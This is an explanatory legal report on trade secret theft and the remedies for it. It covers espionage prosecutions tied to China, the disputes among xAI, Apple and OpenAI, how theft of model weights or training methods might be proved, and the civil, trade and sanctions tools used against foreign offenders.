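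In 2024 Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted Fujian Jinhua of economic espionage and the other charges after a non-jury trial. According to The Star's *Chinese chip maker cleared in US criminal case* (2024), she concluded that prosecutors had not proved that the company misappropriated Micron's data. UMC's guilty plea established that a theft had taken place, but not that its Chinese partner was guilty. Prosecutors face the same difficulty when a state gets technology through a commercial intermediary, whether or not the state meant to create that difficulty.

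The case against Pangang lasted much longer and never reached a verdict. In 2012, prosecutors charged the group and three subsidiaries with economic espionage over the DuPont process. The companies first spent years arguing that the government had not properly delivered the summonses. According to Sidley, a judge repeatedly agreed, which helped prompt a change to the federal rules in 2016.

Pangang also claimed a foreign state's immunity from prosecution. Had that argument succeeded, proving that a company belonged to a government could have also shielded it from trial, making economic espionage charges almost useless against state companies. The Ninth Circuit rejected the argument in 2021 because a company can be a foreign instrumentality under the espionage statute without qualifying for immunity, which requires the state to own a majority of the company directly. In 2025 the court rejected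 a second immunity claim, based on judge-made law, because the companies had not shown that they did work comparable to a government agency's.

The trial opened on 7 July 2026. Six days later the Justice Department dropped the case permanently without giving a reason. Manuel Medrano, a former federal prosecutor, called this "unprecedented and anomalous" in Daily Journal's *DOJ's midtrial exit from Pangang case raises questions, former prosecutors say* (2026). The government had recently disclosed FBI interview notes that it had previously said did not exist. David Ryan, a lawyer quoted in Munger, Tolles & Olson's *David Ryan Quoted in MLex on DOJ’s Midtrial Dismissal* (2026), called that a significant unforced error but cautioned against treating it as the reason for the dismissal, since formal interview reports generally contain the substance of such notes.

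The case was probably also hurt by its age, since the alleged scheme began in the 1990s. Sidley considers the burden of proof formidable for events that old and spread across two countries. The immunity rulings still stand, so the next state-owned defendant will have fewer ways to avoid a trial. Ritti (2026) suggests in *US espionage prosecution of China's Pangang Group collapses, but caselaw endures* that the case may be remembered mainly for these rulings. They did not recover the process, which Pangang had allegedly used to design production lines in China.

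### The split verdict against Huawei

In November 2026 a Brooklyn jury convicted Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and three of its subsidiaries on 10 of 12 counts. The jury deliberated for four days after an 11-week trial (Davis, 2026, *Chinese Tech giant Huawei convicted of stealing trade secrets*). The table groups the convictions by offense, so some rows cover more than one count. It draws on the list in The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese tech giant Huawei convicted in US over Iran sanctions, espionage, fraud*.

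| Charge | Verdict | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Racketeering conspiracy | Not guilty | Huawei operated as a criminal enterprise |
| Conspiracy to obstruct justice | Not guilty | It tried to interfere with the investigation |
| Conspiracy to steal trade secrets | Guilty | It agreed to take technology from competitors and partners |
| Bank fraud, wire fraud and conspiracy to commit them | Guilty | It deceived others for gain, including banks, about its business in Iran |
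| Conspiracy to defraud the United States | Guilty | It obstructed the government's enforcement of sanctions |
| Sanctions violations and conspiracy to commit them | Guilty | It did prohibited business involving Iran |
| Money laundering conspiracy | Guilty | It moved money to support the prohibited business |

The thefts prosecutors described were mostly crude. *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026) lists routers that contained source code copied from a competitor, a secret visit to a rival's trade show booth to photograph circuits, and a robotic arm that a worker carried out of a lab to measure.

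Prosecutors alleged that the man entered the booth after the Chicago show closed for the day. They also alleged that Huawei paid bonuses to employees who obtained competitors' information, according to FreightWaves' *US indictment alleges illicit Huawei exports to North Korea, Iran*.

Huawei's lawyer, Brian Heberlig, answered that prosecutors had built a false story from isolated acts by a few of the company's more than 200,000 employees, and that much of the material was already public. The jurors evidently accepted that Huawei had conspired to steal trade secrets but did not find the racketeering charge proved. The two verdicts are compatible, because a company can agree to steal particular technologies without being run as a criminal enterprise.

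None of the convictions is for economic espionage, although The Jerusalem Post's headline uses the word "espionage". Prosecutors did not have to prove that the Chinese government directed Huawei or benefited from the thefts, so the case is little evidence of how well they could have proved either.

No individual stood trial. Prosecutors had charged Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, with misleading a bank, but she returned to China in 2021 under a deal that also freed two Canadians. Huawei plans to appeal and could owe billions of dollars when the judge sentences it in September 2027. Even a penalty that large may not hurt it much. *Huawei convicted on 10 counts in U.S. trial* (Ganglani, 2026) quotes Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, as saying that "Huawei has already weathered years of sanctions." The company now makes AI chips that compete with Nvidia's in China.

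### Charging hackers who stay abroad

Hackers working for a government rarely enter the country they steal from. In May 2014 US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with economic espionage and other crimes for hacking American companies, including Westinghouse and U.S. Steel. None of the five has stood trial.

The indictment may still have had some effect. In September 2015 China and the United States agreed not to use hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The security company FireEye reported the next year that break-ins by China-based groups had fallen sharply since mid-2014. The indictment was only one possible reason, since China was also reorganizing its military and the United States was threatening sanctions. The improvement did not last. In December 2018 prosecutors charged two men with working with the Ministry of State Security to break into companies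 that manage other firms' computer networks, allegedly gaining a way into those firms' systems too.

In another 2018 indictment, prosecutors alleged that officers from Xu's Jiangsu branch worked with hackers and two employees at the Chinese office of a French aerospace company. One employee allegedly infected a company laptop with malware supplied by an intelligence officer. An AI company that guards separately against hackers and disloyal staff could miss an attack that uses both.

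These indictments are unlikely to put a hacker who stays in China in an American prison, but they restrict where the accused can travel. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who helped military hackers choose which Boeing files to steal, was living in Canada when police arrested him in 2014, and he later received 46 months in a US prison. In July 2025, Italian police arrested Xu Zewei in Milan at the request of the United States, which accuses him of hacking Covid-19 researchers for Chinese intelligence. Indictments also give other companies details of how the attackers got in, and they can support sanctions.

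### How long cases take and how many succeed

Cases against companies have taken longer than cases against individuals. Times in this table run from the first public charge or arrest to the verdict or dismissal, except Huawei's, which starts at the 2020 indictment that added the trade secret charge.

| Defendant | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| John Rogers | About 1 year | Acquitted of conspiracy; 38 months for lying |
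| Walter Liew | Nearly 3 years | Convicted; 15 years |
| Xu Yanjun | About 3½ years | Convicted; 20 years, cut short by an exchange |
| Xiaoqing Zheng | About 3½ years | Convicted of conspiracy; 2 years |
| Ji Wang | More than 4 years | Convicted |
| Fujian Jinhua | More than 5 years | Acquitted |
| Huawei | Nearly 7 years | Convicted on 10 of 12 counts |
| Pangang | About 14 years | Case dropped |

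Eight prominent cases are too few to estimate a conviction rate. The Justice Department has said that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions allege conduct that would benefit China, and that about 60% of its trade secret theft cases have some connection to the country. Those figures cover only the cases prosecutors chose to bring, so they don't measure how much each country steals.

The most detailed count covers the China Initiative, a Justice Department program that ran from November 2018 to February 2022. In 2021, *MIT Technology Review* identified 77 cases against 148 people. Only 19 of the cases included a charge of trade secret theft or economic espionage. Forty of the defendants had pleaded guilty or lost at trial. Another 95 still faced charges, and 71 of them were abroad or otherwise out of reach.

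Prosecutors convicted about 75% of the 53 people whose cases had ended, often through pleas to lesser charges. They had convicted only 27% of everyone charged, partly because nearly half were beyond the reach of a court.

### The dispute over the China Initiative

Critics said the initiative treated people of Chinese descent as suspects and encouraged prosecutors to bring weak cases. Nearly 90% of the defendants *MIT Technology Review* counted were of Chinese heritage. Many of the cases accused academics of failing to disclose Chinese affiliations on grant applications but did not allege that they had stolen a secret. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, a scientist in Tennessee, after his trial ended without a verdict.

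The complaint of bias predates the initiative. In a sample of prosecutions from 1997 to 2015, the lawyer Andrew Kim found that about one in five defendants of Asian descent were never proved guilty of espionage or any other serious crime, about twice the rate for defendants with Western names. Kim inferred ancestry from names, and the cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not prove bias, but it is what one would expect if investigators needed less evidence to charge an Asian defendant.

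The government ended the initiative in February 2022 but did not accept the accusation of bias. Olsen, who had reviewed it, said genuine concern for national security had driven the department's decisions. He acknowledged that grouping cases under one country's name had created a harmful perception that the department held cases against people with ties to China to a lower standard. He promised to supervise research grant cases more closely and said the department would continue to prosecute espionage by China and other states.

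Olsen's defense is stronger for the theft cases than for the grant cases. Xu's recruitment of engineers was a real intelligence operation, and Zheng did steal turbine files. A professor's incomplete form is poor evidence of espionage, and grouping both kinds of case under one initiative made the difference harder to see. The failures against Pangang and Rogers show that weak or unlucky prosecutions were not unique to the initiative, since prosecutors charged Pangang before it began and Rogers after it ended.

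Weak cases can also damage security. In a survey published in 2023 of about 1,300 US-based academics of Chinese descent, 72% said they did not feel safe as researchers. The GE engineer who helped catch Xu was born in China. Someone in that position may be less willing to report an approach from a foreign official if they expect to become the suspect.

### What prosecution can do to a patient service

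An intelligence service can replace an arrested officer, and its government can negotiate for the officer's return. Diplomacy has affected prosecutions both before trial, as with Meng's return, and after sentencing, as with Xu's release. White (2026) reports in *China's government intervenes to show Michigan scientists were carrying worms* that the Chinese government helped get charges dropped against three Chinese scientists in Michigan in February 2026, in a case that did not involve trade secrets.

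A trial can do more lasting damage by making the intelligence service's methods public. After Xu's trial, any company could teach its staff to be wary of an invitation to give an expenses-paid lecture, followed by requests for technical details and a list of files. The service can change its methods, but it still has to find people with access and persuade them to help, and each person it approaches might report it.

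Prosecution seldom stops the transfer of secrets. The FBI stopped it in Xu's case because it learned of the recruitment attempt before GE's secrets had left the company. Investigators caught Wang after he had taken the files but before he could start his business, which would need a factory and investors. Someone who stole a model's weights would need neither to use them, so criminal law helps an AI company most if an employee reports a suspicious invitation and the company calls the FBI before anything is stolen.

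## Lawsuits between AI companies

A company that thinks a departing employee took its secrets can sue the employee, the new employer or both without waiting for prosecutors, and a judge may act within days. To win, it has to identify the secret, show that the defendant wrongfully acquired, used or disclosed it, and prove what the theft cost it or earned the defendant. If it sues the new employer, it also needs evidence of what that employer did. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has so far failed on this point. It quickly won an order against an engineer, then lost twice against OpenAI, which had offered him a job.

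### xAI's case against Xuechen Li

Xuechen Li, one of xAI's first engineers, signed its confidentiality agreement in February 2024. OpenAI offered him a job on 28 July 2025, and he had accepted by 1 August. xAI alleges that he uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account before leaving. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), it also alleges that he sold about $7 million of company stock three days before he quit and later admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present. Li has denied wrongdoing.

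xAI's precautions resembled those that courts have accepted in other cases. The law firm Beck Reed Riden describes them in a series of posts that includes Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. xAI said that only a small group could see Grok's code, that it monitored unusual downloads, and that departing employees had to certify that they had returned or deleted everything confidential. Li allegedly signed that certificate and broke it almost immediately.

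xAI sued Li on 28 August 2025, and five days later Judge Rita Lin granted a temporary restraining order, a short-term order that a judge can make before hearing all the evidence. Li's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that she would issue one, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). The terms appear in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025). Li had three business days to hand over his devices and online accounts for a forensic examination, return any papers, and list every place where he had stored xAI's confidential information. He could not delete anything. He also could not work on generative AI for OpenAI or any other competitor, or even discuss the subject with their staff, until xAI confirmed that its information was gone from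 his devices and accounts.

That last term is strict, but it depended on the files rather than on what Li knew. He could have taken the job once xAI had confirmed the deletion.

A criminal investigation complicated the search for copies. The day before xAI sued, FBI agents had searched Li's home, car and hotel room and seized three phones and several computers. Prosecutors could use anything he told xAI about where he had stored its code, so he invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. On 9 September Lin ruled that he must sit for questioning but could refuse to answer particular questions. A civil jury, unlike a criminal one, may hold such silence against a defendant, so his refusal to answer might help xAI win at trial without helping it find a missing copy.

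The case was still pending in June 2026, according to *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Stempel, 2026). No criminal charges against Li appear to be public.

### Describing the secret

The owner of a trade secret has to tell the court what the secret is, which is difficult when the software runs to millions of lines. Beck Reed Riden notes that xAI's first complaint against OpenAI referred generally to code and infrastructure. The amended version listed Grok's source code and architecture, its training and fine-tuning processes, the design of the clusters that run it, and the cabling, power and cooling of xAI's data centers. Such a long list can be hard to defend, because much of any large code base is routine or open-source and a defendant can attack each category by finding parts of it in published research.

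California's trade secret law requires the owner to describe the secret with reasonable particularity before demanding evidence about it from the defendant. In *Quintara v. Ruifeng* (2025), a dispute between a DNA-sequencing company and its former business partner, the Ninth Circuit held that the federal DTSA contains no such rule. The trial judge had struck most of Quintara's claimed secrets early in the case because the descriptions were too vague. The appeals court held that whether a description is precise enough is a question of fact, usually decided at summary judgment or trial.

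An AI company that sues in California under the federal statute alone can therefore see some of a rival's records before it has to finalize its description of its trade secrets. This is fair to an owner who cannot yet know which of its files the rival is using, but it also lets an unscrupulous owner read the rival's records and then claim whatever it finds there as its own.

A company that describes its secret vaguely can still lose the case later. In *IDX v. Epic* (2002), the Seventh Circuit rejected a 43-page description of a medical software package because it did not separate the secrets from features that any such package would have. In *Next Payment v. CLEAResult* (2026), the same court again considered how a software owner must describe its secret. An AI company would do much better to describe a particular schedule for changing the mix of data during training, with the actual proportions,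 than to claim "our training pipeline." It could file the description under seal so that other rivals cannot read it.

The owner's claim also fails if competitors could readily have worked out the secret by proper means. In AI, a defendant can often point to a published paper that comes close to the claimed secret. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the side with the burden of proof loses. The federal definition of a trade secret requires that the information not be readily ascertainable by proper means, which suggests that the owner must prove this. California's definition has no such requirement, so under state law the defendant has to raise the issue. The Ninth Circuit addressed the burden in July 2026 in *Comet v. XP Power*, a case about power equipment for chip factories in which a jury had awarded Comet $40 million.

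### Why xAI lost against OpenAI

xAI sued OpenAI itself in September 2025. Eight of its engineers and executives had left in quick succession that summer, and nearly all had gone to OpenAI. Besides Li, xAI accused a second engineer of copying source code to a personal device. Two of the departing employees had exchanged encrypted messages with the same OpenAI recruiter at about the time they took files.

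The evidence about the others was much thinner. According to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026), two had kept work chats on their own devices, and one had tried and failed to open an xAI document about data centers after starting at OpenAI. xAI did not accuse two others of taking anything.

Judge Lin, who is also hearing the case against Li, dismissed the suit on 24 February 2026. She wrote that xAI might have claims against a couple of its former employees, but it had sued only OpenAI, and "notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself". xAI alleged no facts showing that OpenAI encouraged the copying or that the new hires used stolen files after joining. Lin assessed only the complaint, so her ruling does not establish that OpenAI received none of the files.

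Improperly acquiring a secret can be enough for liability, but when an engineer copies a file to a personal account, the new employer does not yet have it. An employer can also be liable for what its staff do as part of their jobs, but these employees allegedly copied the files while they still worked for xAI. Li never worked for OpenAI, because it withdrew his offer.

Beck Reed Riden suggests that xAI's early success against Li weakened its case against OpenAI. The restraining order kept Li out of OpenAI, so xAI could not argue that OpenAI had used his files. xAI was surely right to ask for the order anyway, because keeping the code from a rival mattered more than having a stronger lawsuit over its loss.

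In some states xAI could also have argued inevitable disclosure, the theory that an engineer who moves to a nearly identical job cannot help using the old employer's secrets. California courts reject this theory because it would work like a noncompete agreement, which the state bans.

Lin gave xAI three weeks to revise its complaint. xAI asked to pause the case for six months while it investigated, but she refused, saying it should have investigated before suing (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026)). The revised complaint focused on a presentation Li had given while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI alleged that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and other late stages of training, areas that Li understood, and that OpenAI wanted the secrets of Grok 4, released that July.

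On 15 June 2026 Lin dismissed the suit again, this time with prejudice, which means xAI cannot file another version. She reasoned that employers routinely ask candidates about earlier projects, and that such a request does not support an inference that OpenAI pushed Li to reveal anything confidential. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) quotes her warning that a different rule could expose employers "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work". She also found that xAI had not shown OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed a secret.

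xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI has asked for about $1 million in legal fees on the ground that xAI sued in bad faith, Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026) reports. Courts seldom grant such requests. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit reversed a fee award because even a meritless trade secret claim does not justify one without evidence of an improper motive.

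Under Lin's rule, an owner whose complaint alleges too few facts may lose the case before seeing the evidence that a rival used stolen code, which is usually inside the rival's own systems. A company could also benefit from a thief's files by taking care not to ask where they came from. But a looser rule would let any large company force a smaller one to disclose its records, which would themselves be secrets, just by pointing to a few hires. Engineers who had taken nothing might also find it harder to change jobs. Lin's approach seems right when the owner can't point to anything the employer did, though some real thefts will go without a remedy.

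An owner can improve its position by writing to the new employer as soon as it discovers the copying. The employer then has reason to know where the files came from, and takes a much greater legal risk if it uses them or lets the engineer keep them.

Lawsuits offer much less protection against what candidates reveal in interviews. If a lab interviews a dozen researchers from the same competitor and asks each what worked, it might learn a good part of a training recipe without receiving any files. The competitor would have trouble proving that the lab did anything wrong unless the interviewers pressed for confidential details or knew they were hearing them.

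### Proving that a model contains a stolen method

If xAI's suit had survived, xAI would have had to prove that OpenAI used the stolen material. In older cases, the product itself often contained evidence of the theft. *Autodesk v. ZWCAD* (2015) went ahead partly because the defendant's design software had the same oddities and bugs as Autodesk's. But companies don't ship training code with a chatbot. The code produces the weights, and many different training recipes can produce models with similar abilities, so customers and competitors can't tell which recipe a company used.

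Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have admitted that their companies do not fully understand how their models work. The law firm Beck Reed Riden calls this a black box problem and asks how a plaintiff could then trace a capability back to a stolen file.

That worry is justified before a suit reaches discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, but less so afterward. The owner has to prove that the rival used the secret, not that the secret made the model good at mathematics. A person can read the script that trained a model without understanding the model's inner workings. Labs usually keep detailed records of their training runs because they need to repeat successful ones and find out why others failed.

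| Evidence | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code history | Copied passages, and who added them and when | An engineer can rewrite the code from memory |
| Training settings | The same unusual choices, soon after a new hire arrived | Two labs may have read the same paper |
| Records of experiments | Whether the lab found the method by its own trial and error | Someone who knows the answer can run a few experiments for show |
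| Messages and device images | Whether anyone opened, shared or discussed the files | People delete messages and wipe devices |
| Model weights | A close match, which would mean that someone copied the model | They reveal little about stolen code or training methods |

Records of failed experiments may be the most useful evidence. A lab that discovered a method honestly will usually have records of attempts that didn't work, and these can clear it if it is wrongly accused. If a lab's records show no failed attempts before it used a setting that took the trade secret's owner a year to find, the lab will need to explain how it found that setting.

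Theft of weights would be easier to prove than theft of a training recipe. Two models trained separately from random starting points end up with different weights, so an expert who compared the files could recognize a copy, probably even after the thief had trained it further. The owner would still have to persuade a judge to order the rival to produce its weights. The judge would probably have an independent expert compare the two sets, because neither company would want the other to see its weights.

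Owners can sometimes argue instead that a rival developed its product too quickly to have done so independently. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), a self-driving car company accused its former chief executive and another former manager of taking its source code to a start-up called AllRide. WeRide could not yet compare the two companies' code, but its expert testified that nobody could have independently developed the driving abilities AllRide demonstrated ten weeks after one of the two managers left. AllRide had also mounted its radar at the front center of the roof, an unusual position that suited WeRide's code. Judge Edward Davila granted a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until trial.

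Theft is harder to infer from rapid progress in language models. Leading labs all improve quickly and release new models every few months, so a sudden gain is weak evidence. A small lab that jumped from far behind to the front would look more suspicious, but it might have copied a competitor's model through its public interface or just had a good idea.

Judge Davila later ruled against AllRide as a penalty for destroying evidence, so WeRide never had to prove the rest of its case. A defendant that deletes its training logs after being sued could lose for that reason alone.

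### Tying damages to the secret

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), an owner that proves a defendant used its trade secret can recover its losses and the defendant's gains, but only the amounts that the misappropriation caused. The Fifth Circuit addressed the link between damages and the secret in a 2026 ruling in a suit by the plastics company Trinseo. This link is especially hard to prove for AI models, because a model is the product of thousands of techniques as well as data, chips and staff.

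Suppose a model would have cost a rival $500 million to train, a stolen recipe cut that cost by a tenth, and the rival earned $2 billion from the model. The recipe saved the rival $50 million. To claim a share of the $2 billion instead, the owner would have to show how much of that revenue came from the recipe. An expert could train small models with and without the recipe and measure the difference, but the rival would correctly object that results from small models don't always hold for large ones.

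Even the $50 million is not certain. In *Syntel v. TriZetto* (2023), the Second Circuit threw out a $285 million award for development costs that Syntel had avoided, because TriZetto could still use its secrets and an injunction already barred Syntel from using them. Courts elsewhere have been more willing to award such costs. An AI company whose training recipe leaks to one rival is in a similar position to TriZetto, since it still has the recipe and has mainly lost its lead.

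If a court cannot measure the owner's loss or the other company's gain, it can set a reasonable royalty, which is roughly what the two companies would have agreed on for a license. That figure is close to a guess when the secret is a recipe that its owner would never have licensed to a competitor.

### Apple's case against OpenAI

Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed on 10 July 2026, concerns consumer devices rather than models. It differs from xAI's suit mainly in who is accused and what they are accused of doing. The defendants include OpenAI's hardware chief, Tang Yew Tan, a former Apple employee, and Chang Liu, a former iPhone engineer. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026), Apple alleges that they used its confidential information to develop OpenAI's hardware and to get more information from Apple employees in job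 interviews. Apple also alleges that they taught new hires how to avoid scrutiny when leaving the company.

The xAI and Apple suits against OpenAI involve the same legal test but quite different allegations, although The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* describes their central questions as almost identical. xAI mostly described what people did before they reached OpenAI, while Apple describes what a senior OpenAI manager allegedly did as part of the job. If Apple can prove it, OpenAI could hardly call it the private misconduct of a new recruit.

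OpenAI denies the allegations and says it neither needs nor wants Apple's secrets. It says Apple is portraying "ordinary job interviews as acts of trade secret misappropriation" to stop its staff from leaving. Hundreds of Apple employees have moved to OpenAI, so Apple has a motive to discourage others.

Davila, who also decided *WeRide* and *Autodesk*, is hearing the case. On 13 October he ordered OpenAI to hand over some documents on a faster schedule and allowed Apple to question three people and a company representative under oath. He called Apple's concern about preserving evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*. xAI's suit against OpenAI did not reach this stage.

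At a hearing the next day, Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction barring the use of Apple's proprietary information, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). He was less receptive to Apple's request to inspect every device and repository that held its secrets, calling it a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer answered that the inspection would cover only a small number of employees. OpenAI's motion to dismiss the whole case was pending at the time.

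OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed information while the case continues and to make forensic copies of 14 employees' devices, according to Levytam's *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (2026). AppleInsider wrote in the headline of *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026) that OpenAI "seemingly admits" having them. That reads too much into the promise, since a company with no stolen files gives up nothing by agreeing not to use them. In late October, Davila ordered OpenAI to provide more information about its recruiting and its employees' devices and tools (AppleInsider, *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information*, 2026).

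OpenAI has made a similar accusation in return. It says a former employee who had come from Apple and later returned there sent more than a hundred confidential files about an unreleased device to personal accounts and presented OpenAI's plans to senior Apple executives. Apple says it has found no evidence of this. If OpenAI brings a counterclaim, it will have to show what Apple did with the information, which xAI failed to do in its own case. The alleged presentation to executives would help, because it would mean the information had reached the company.

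Apple may also find it easier than an AI company would to prove that its trade secrets were used. Once OpenAI sells a device, Apple's engineers can buy one and take it apart.

### What an order can undo

These suits work best in the first few weeks. xAI got its order against Li in five days, and the order covered phones, laptops and cloud accounts. The criminal cases against Ding and others took years. An order like this can prevent most of the harm if the engineer has copied files but not yet passed them on, and obeys the court.

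The lawsuits also put pressure on the new employer before the plaintiff has proved anything. OpenAI withdrew Li's offer, and it made its promises to Apple before Davila had ruled on the injunction. OpenAI has particular reason to avoid a dispute over who owns its next product because it is preparing to go public. Many of these suits settle, as Waymo's against Uber did. A company with a weak case can use the same pressure mainly to frighten its staff out of leaving, as OpenAI accuses both xAI and Apple of doing.

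A court has much less power over a method once people have learned it. It can order an engineer to delete a file and not to use a secret, but it can't check whether the engineer is drawing on a remembered learning-rate schedule when choosing a new one. If the engineer has explained the method to colleagues, the owner would have to trace it through many people's work. A judge could forbid a company to sell a model trained with a stolen method, but the owner would first have to prove that the company used it, and by then the company might have replaced the model.

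Judges sometimes limit an injunction to the head start the thief gained, which is the time an honest competitor would have needed to develop the same thing. For a training method, that might be six months. xAI spent nearly nine months on its suit against OpenAI without getting past the complaint, so the head start could run out before trial even in a case the plaintiff goes on to win.

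## Legal remedies once stolen material is abroad or published

An American court can make a foreign company pay for what it did abroad with a stolen trade secret if the case has some link to the United States. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1837, the federal trade secret laws apply to conduct outside the country if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or company, or if someone committed "an act in furtherance of the offense" in the United States. Congress wrote that section for criminal cases in 1996 and gave owners the right to sue under the same chapter in 2016. In 2024 the Seventh Circuit held that § 1837 covers those suits too.

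### Damages for sales abroad

That ruling came in a dispute between the two main makers of professional two-way radios, Motorola and the Chinese company Hytera. According to the court's opinion (Hamilton, 2024, *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd*), Hytera had struggled for years to build a digital radio as good as Motorola's. In 2007 its chief executive approached a Motorola engineer in Malaysia and offered him shares later worth about $2.5 million. Two more engineers followed him, one of whom was secretly on both companies' payrolls while he downloaded documents Hytera had asked for. The two later recruits took more than 10,000 technical documents, some of them from Compass, the system from which Hanjuan Jin had taken files the year before. Hytera's code later contained the same small errors as Motorola's, in the same places.

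On appeal, Hytera no longer denied the theft but argued that Motorola could not recover profits on radios sold outside the United States. The court disagreed, because Hytera had shown the radios at American trade shows, and marketing a product that contains a secret is one way of using the secret. Motorola could therefore seek all of Hytera's worldwide profits from the theft as damages, without showing that a trade show had led to any particular foreign sale.

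Motorola did much worse under copyright law, where it had to prove an infringement inside the United States. It said the engineers had downloaded its code from a server in Illinois, but it kept copies of the database on servers around the world and could not show which server they had used. The court expected the copyright award to shrink to about a tenth of its original size.

An American AI company would usually meet the trade secret test easily, since copying a weights file from a data center in Virginia is an act in the United States. But other courts may not go as far as the Seventh Circuit. *More Thoughts on the Seventh Circuit's Motorola Decision* (Transnational Litigation Blog, 2024) finds the ruling hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's caution about applying American law abroad. The ruling also does not bind the Ninth Circuit, where many AI companies would sue.

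### What Motorola has collected

| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Jury's award, 2020 | $764.6 million |
| Trial judge's reduced award | $543.7 million |
| Trade secret damages upheld on appeal, 2024 | $407.4 million |
| Paid against the judgment by 4 July 2026 | $232 million |

Motorola sued in March 2017 and took more than nine years to collect that $232 million. Critical Communications Review reports that Motorola received $60 million of it in the first half of 2026, and has separately received $61 million in royalties on later radios. The trial court still has to recalculate the copyright award.

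Hytera fought the case at every stage. Hamilton writes that it deleted stolen documents, presented fabricated evidence of its research costs and obstructed attempts to find its assets. According to Motorola Solutions' public summary of the dispute, Hytera made its first royalty payment only after the trial court held it in contempt in August 2023.

Hytera also started a lawsuit in Shenzhen over its current radios and kept it secret for a long time. In April 2024 the American judge banned sales of those radios worldwide and fined Hytera $1 million a day for failing to withdraw the Chinese suit. Two weeks later, at Hytera's emergency request, the appeals court put the sanctions on hold. In July 2026, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Questions Contempt On Hytera Radio Redesign*, appeals judges seemed unsure whether Motorola was entitled to any royalties on the redesigned radios.

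The $232 million is a large sum, but Hytera had something to lose by ignoring the court because it had American subsidiaries and wanted to keep selling to customers around the world. A Chinese company with no assets or customers in the United States could ignore such a judgment more safely, because Chinese courts have seldom enforced American judgments.

### Import bans

The US International Trade Commission can order customs officers to block goods whose makers competed unfairly, including by stealing trade secrets. It cannot award damages, but its import bans work without having to collect money from anyone abroad. In *TianRui v. ITC* (2011), a federal appeals court upheld a ten-year ban on importing railway wheels that a Chinese company had made with an American firm's secret process, even though the theft took place entirely in China.

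The threat of an import ban can push a defendant to pay quickly. In February 2021 the commission barred the South Korean battery maker SK Innovation from importing certain batteries for ten years, as a penalty for destroying evidence in a trade secret case brought by its rival LG. SK, which was building a factory in Georgia to supply electric cars, settled two months later for about $1.8 billion, roughly two years after LG filed its complaint.

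This remedy works poorly for weights because the commission's power covers only "articles". In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a dispute over digital models of teeth sent from Pakistan to Texas, the same appeals court held that an article must be a physical thing. The commission could therefore keep out a robot or phone containing stolen weights, but it could do nothing about a chatbot that runs on servers abroad and answers American customers over the internet, which is how most companies would sell a large model.

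### The Entity List

The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign companies and institutes that may not receive American goods, software or technology without a license. The government can add a company without a trial if it has reasonable cause to believe that the company has acted or may act against American national security or foreign policy.

Fujian Jinhua, the memory-chip maker accused of using Micron's designs, shows how much a listing can hurt a company. The department listed it in October 2018, days before prosecutors announced their charges. American equipment makers pulled their engineers out of its new factory, and its plans for mass production stalled. By the time a judge acquitted the company more than five years later, the listing had already done about as much damage as a conviction could have. Listing is therefore a way to act against a guilty company without waiting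 for a conviction, but it can also do unjust harm to an innocent one.

The Entity List worked on Jinhua because a chip factory needs American machines. Huawei, which the department listed in 2019, had far more money, and it had other customers. Sisak and Neumeister report that it still does robust business outside the United States and the allied countries that have shut it out. A company with stolen weights would fall between the two. It needs advanced chips, and losing access to American ones would make its service slower and more expensive. But it could run the model on Chinese chips or rent computing power through a company that is not on the list.

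### Sanctions for trade secret theft

Since January 2023 the government has also had a law written for this purpose, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. Its text in the U.S. Code requires the president to report to Congress every year on foreign people and organizations that took part in, supported or benefited from significant theft of American trade secrets, and that knew or should have known they were doing so. The theft must have happened on or after 5 January 2023 and must pose a significant threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy. For each organization named, the president must impose at least five of twelve measures, unless a waiver is in the national interest. The measures include freezing property, cutting off bank transfers, refusing visas to executives and adding the organization to the Entity List. The act expires in January 2030.

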